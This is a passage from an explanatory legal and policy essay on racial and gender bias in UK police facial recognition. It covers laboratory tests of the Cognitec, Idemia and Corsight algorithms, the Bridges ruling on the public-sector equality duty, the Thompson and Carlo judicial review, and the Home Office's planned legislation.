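The National Physical Laboratory found that most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the search image. In a test at a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of Black women and white men in both the searches and the database, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4 per cent. Real searches are not balanced this way. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, in which about 1 per cent of people are Black women and 69 per cent are white men, Black women made up 9 per cent of these false candidates and white men 29 per cent. The laboratory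 noted that who the police search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. The share for Black women was still about nine times their share of arrests, partly because the test database held far more of them than a real one would.

The laboratory left out the officers who check the candidates. Good checking would catch many of these errors, but it does not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, describes an inspection report from that November on retrospective searches. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before officers acted on it. Inspectors also found that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The laboratory used mostly good photographs, so its error rates may well understate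 the errors in searches like those.

### Two other products

Bias of this size is avoidable. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm by Idemia for a new matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and falsely matched nobody who was not.

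Idemia's results differed between groups only outside the range of thresholds at which it made no errors. At a lower threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 2 per cent, the rate was 2.4 per cent for both Black and Asian people and 1.5 per cent for white people, a difference that was not significant. Cognitec's gap was much larger at a similar overall rate. Since both products were tested on the same faces, the difference between them must come mainly from the software, so results for one product are weak evidence about another. With worse photographs, Idemia's error-free range would presumably shrink and might disappear.

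The latest of these tests, from March 2026, is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, which covers the live system that Essex Police uses. The laboratory replayed its 2022 video against a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software found 89 per cent of the people on the list. Only three volunteers got false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The woman received five of the seven alerts. The laboratory found no significant difference and judged the software equitable at this setting, but a result based on three people is even weaker evidence than one based on seven.

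At a threshold of 50 there were ten such volunteers, and the difference became significant. The false positive rate was 1.71 per cent for Black people, 0.20 per cent for Asian people and zero for white people. For Black women it was 2.67 per cent, which scales to about 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000 images. National police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the National Physical Laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting. The system passed with a list of 1,800. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the summary on the police website by Science & Technology in Policing, lists 50 among the thresholds considered but gives findings on demographic differences only for 55 and 63.

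University of Cambridge researchers had already tested the Essex system in 2025 with paid actors, and it did much worse. Biometric Update reported that at a threshold of 55 it correctly identified only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist. False alerts were extremely rare, but Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying that four of the six involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. They thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right given that there were only six alerts.

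Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". That is too strong, because although it fairly describes the laboratory's result at 55, it does not account for the Cambridge figures or the significant differences at 50 and below.

The Cambridge team also found a disparity in correct matches. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. The laboratory's results for men were similar at a threshold of 55, where the system identified 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of white men. However, the differences between groups were not significant, and more of the Black volunteers had attended on the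 day with the best results. If two people are wanted for the same offence and the cameras are more likely to pick out the Black one, the system is treating them unequally, even if both are properly on the list and any match would be correct. A test that counted only false alerts would not reveal this disparity.

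## What the ruling means for other public bodies and algorithms

A claimant can rely on *Bridges* without proving that a public body's algorithm is biased. They need only show that algorithms of that kind carry a known risk of bias and that the body took no reasonable steps to check whether its own was biased. The Court of Appeal's ruling binds the High Court, which hears most judicial reviews in England and Wales, unless the Supreme Court or Parliament changes the rule. In Scotland, where section 149 also applies, the ruling is only persuasive.

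After finding the breach, the judges said they hoped other police forces would do everything reasonable to check their software for bias. That statement is not binding, because only the reasoning the judges needed to reach their result binds.

The court's hope concerned only police forces and facial recognition, but the binding part of its ruling is wider. The reasoning about missing information did not depend on cameras or policing, so it should apply equally to the other systems that Maxwell and Tomlinson list, such as the Home Office's algorithms for processing applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, or those that councils use to assess housing benefit claims and to predict which children are at risk of abuse.

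### Who has to do the testing

Maxwell and Tomlinson argue that the ruling puts the burden of testing on government rather than on the people an algorithm affects. Their reason is that someone who has lost a benefit usually has no access to the source code, training data or record of past results, and couldn't afford an expert to analyse them anyway. Even Bridges, who had an expert witness, could not get the training data.

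The Hague District Court dealt with a similar problem in *NJCM v The Netherlands*, a case about SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefits fraud. The claimants said SyRI might be biased against migrants or poorer people. The government would not disclose how the system worked, so the court could not tell whether the claimants were right. The court counted that uncertainty against the government when it held that SyRI violated the right to private life.

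The Dutch court went further than the Court of Appeal. It relied partly on uncertainty about SyRI to find the system itself unlawful, whereas the Court of Appeal concluded from the uncertainty about NeoFace only that the police had failed to enquire. *Bridges* therefore shifts the burden of testing algorithms to government, but does not require it to prove that every algorithm is fair.

The duty applies while a public body is still considering a policy, before it buys anything. Choosing a product is often the most important decision the body will make, and if it signs a contract before testing the software, it makes that decision without knowing what the tests would show. The duty continues after the purchase, and each new version of the software could make earlier test results out of date.

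### Algorithms that make predictions

Maxwell and Tomlinson describe two ways an algorithm can discriminate. Its training data may come mostly from one group, so the algorithm works less well for others, which was the worry about NeoFace. Or the data may reflect existing inequalities, which the algorithm then reproduces. If police have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely for years, a tool trained on their records may predict more crime by Black people.

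Bias of the second sort is harder to test for. A tester can check a facial recognition match against the person's real identity. As Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a tester cannot do the same for a prediction of reoffending when it is made, because the event has not happened and may never happen. The tester could wait and use later arrests, but if the police arrest one group more readily, those records contain the same bias as the training data and a biased tool will look accurate. An authority with a tool like this would probably have to examine where its records came from as well as count errors.

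No court seems to have settled any of this. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a barristers' blog post about an April 2026 judgment, says that the courts had last discussed AI in public decision-making in *Bridges*, more than five years earlier. Cases are probably rare more because suing is difficult than because public bodies always comply. People often don't know that an algorithm helped make a decision about them, and a claimant normally has to start a judicial review within three months.

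The government maintained, in a reply to a parliamentary committee reported by Computer Weekly, that independent testing of live facial recognition algorithms ensured that police forces were now satisfying the equality duty. Testing removes the fault that the court found in South Wales, but it doesn't ensure compliance by itself. A force also has to consider the results, which must be relevant to the product, threshold and watchlists it uses.

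### Limits of the ruling

The equality duty binds public authorities, and private organisations when they exercise public functions. A company running a prison would have to comply in that role, but a shop that scans its customers' faces does not have to, and very probably neither does a company such as NEC that only sells software to the police. The separate ban on discrimination does apply to private businesses. Sargeant and colleagues use a lender as one of their examples and argue that even a formally neutral rule, such as withholding an algorithm's less certain predictions from staff, could discriminate unlawfully. But a customer who brought that claim would have to start with evidence of a disadvantage, and *Bridges* would not help them.

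Winning a claim under the duty may also change little. The Equality Act does not let people sue for damages over a breach of section 149, so a claimant may get only a declaration, as Bridges did. An authority that then investigates properly can keep using the algorithm, provided that doing so is not unlawful discrimination.

The court also did not specify a measure of bias or an acceptable level of it. This gives authorities wide discretion, because the same software can look fair at one threshold and unfair at another. But since the judges rejected Edgell's review, a public body needs a measure that could reveal bias if it exists, and someone competent to apply it. Beyond that, a court would probably accept any reasonable choice.

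### Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police

The next major challenge to live facial recognition did not rely on the equality duty. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. Thompson is a Black man who volunteers with a group supporting young people affected by violence. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a judicial review of the policy that the force adopted that September.

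Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. Their argument resembled the first ground on which Bridges had won. Two judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows live facial recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also limits who can go on a watchlist. The judges considered these rules materially different from the ones in South Wales.

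The claimants in the Thompson case made no challenge under section 149. They raised the possibility that the cameras would disproportionately affect ethnic minority communities, but the judges were not persuaded, on the arguments and evidence before them, that this made the policy unlawful. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks* that the judges dealt only with the issues the claimants had put to them. The case therefore does not weaken the Court of Appeal's equality holding in *Bridges*, which the High Court had no power to overrule anyway.

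William Page of Birmingham Law School called the omission "a missed opportunity" on the law blog Inforrm. Under the policy, officers who authorise a deployment "should consider" whether it is likely to affect particular protected groups. Page doubts that this prevents a racially discriminatory choice of locations.

A claim about the software would probably have been weaker than Bridges's, because the Metropolitan Police had taken part in the National Physical Laboratory's test of NeoFace. Thompson's experience would not have strengthened it much, since software that confuses two brothers is not necessarily biased by race.

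The choice of locations looks easier to challenge. According to Page, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each one on three years of crime data, and treats the top quarter in each command area as hotspots. Recorded crime depends partly on where the police have been looking. The judgment does not settle whether the force ever examined if its grid concentrates the cameras on particular ethnic groups. If the force never did, the reasoning in *Bridges* would apply to the grid much as it did to the software.

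Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and by 30 April Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026) was asking supporters to fund it. There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December 2026. The appeal would presumably be about discretion again, the only issue the claimants argued.

### The Police National Database

South Wales Police lost because it had not looked for bias. The Police National Database is a harder legal case because the authorities had the National Physical Laboratory test the database's Cognitec algorithm, and the laboratory found bias. UK police forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the database, which holds some 19 million custody images.

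The authorities knew this long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by the Guardian and Liberty's journalism unit, used internal police documents to reconstruct what happened:

- **2022:** Home Office tests of the updated algorithm found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups.
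- **September 2024:** Police leaders learned from the laboratory's review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher face-match threshold.
- **October 2024:** The council reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.
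- **December 2025:** The Home Office published the results.

At the current rate, forces would have run roughly 350,000 searches between the reversal and the publication.

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but described a significant loss of operational effectiveness.

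The figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In laboratory tests at a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm still found around nine in ten of the people who were in the database. If it did as well in real searches, most of the lost matches must have been false, and the police lost much less than they thought. But real searches often use worse photographs, which lower the scores of correct matches too, so the police probably lost some good leads. The council needed to know what proportion of the lost matches were correct before it could weigh the bias against the benefits.

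The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the results, cited the equality duty and described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It said that, in response, the Home Office had bought a new algorithm that could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It also said the police had reissued their training and guidance, and the chiefs' council had updated its equality assessments. The *Summary* emphasised that a trained user and an investigating officer both examine every possible match.

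In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She called this "disappointing" and asked for urgent clarity. This is another gap in *Bridges*, which requires an authority to inform itself but does not require it to tell a regulator or the public what it finds.

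### What the duty requires once bias is known

Choosing the lower threshold did not automatically breach the duty. The council knew about the bias and what it would lose by reducing it, and the duty leaves it to the authority to weigh one against the other. A court would want to see how seriously it had done this, including whether it had considered intermediate thresholds or extra checks for the groups most at risk, and whether it had found out how many of the lost leads were real.

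The date of the updated equality assessments, which the Home Office did not give, matters for the same reason. If the council wrote them before it reversed the order, they could be good evidence of due regard. If it wrote them as publication approached, a court might treat them much as the court in *Bridges* treated NEC's late assurances.

Individual forces may be in a weaker position than the council. Each chief constable owes the duty separately and cannot delegate it, so a force that kept searching the database could not assume that the council had considered equality for it. The force would have needed to know about the bias and consider it, although it could reasonably have relied on the laboratory's results.

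Human checking also matters more at this stage, because an authority that has measured a bias can count the checks as a way of limiting the harm. But the authority needs grounds for thinking the checks work. Sargeant and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people rely too heavily on a model's recommendations, even incorrect ones.

The inspectorate's report of November 2026 raises the same doubt about the police. According to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, inspectors found that some investigators did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Wilding and Boffey reported that forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the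 police have questioned because of a false match.

These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence. An authority with good evidence for the checks could reasonably have trusted them in 2024. Because the duty is continuing, the authority would now have to reconsider, and reissuing the same guidance would hardly be enough unless it also checked whether officers follow it.

The ban on discrimination may now be the greater legal risk, because anyone the police wrongly pursued after a search can cite the published results. The police would have to show that their choice of threshold was a proportionate way of catching offenders. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Identifying violent offenders is more than a convenience, but the police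 would struggle to justify the lower threshold if most of the extra leads were false or a less biased product was available.

### The plan for legislation

In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework, including testing protocols to guard against bias. In its response of 4 November 2026, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, the Home Office promised to make clear that any technology used by law enforcement "must be rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race.

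The plan would go beyond *Bridges* in two ways. It would require independent testing, while the ruling requires reasonable steps, which may or may not include an independent test. It would also cover every technology, including new ones with no record of problems, while the ruling clearly applies only where there is some reason to suspect bias. But the plan is narrower than the equality duty, which also covers characteristics such as disability and religion. Facial differences caused by a disability could plausibly affect how well this software works, so police would still have to consider them under section 149.

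A new watchdog would monitor the police and could, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. At present, stopping a force usually depends on someone like Bridges being willing to sue. The government also intends to write a code of practice for the police and another for private businesses, including shops. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the main framework will cover other public bodies too, but the promise about bias testing refers only to law enforcement.

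The announcement does not say which measure of bias testers should use or how large a difference would be acceptable. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how national technical standards would emerge, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. A law that required a test but set no standard for passing it would leave police forces to judge the results for themselves, much as they do now.

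The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine technology in policing, and mentioned concerns about bias in facial recognition. The replacement algorithm for the Police National Database is also running late. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected it to be operating in 2026, but according to the November announcement, forces can start to adopt it in 2027.
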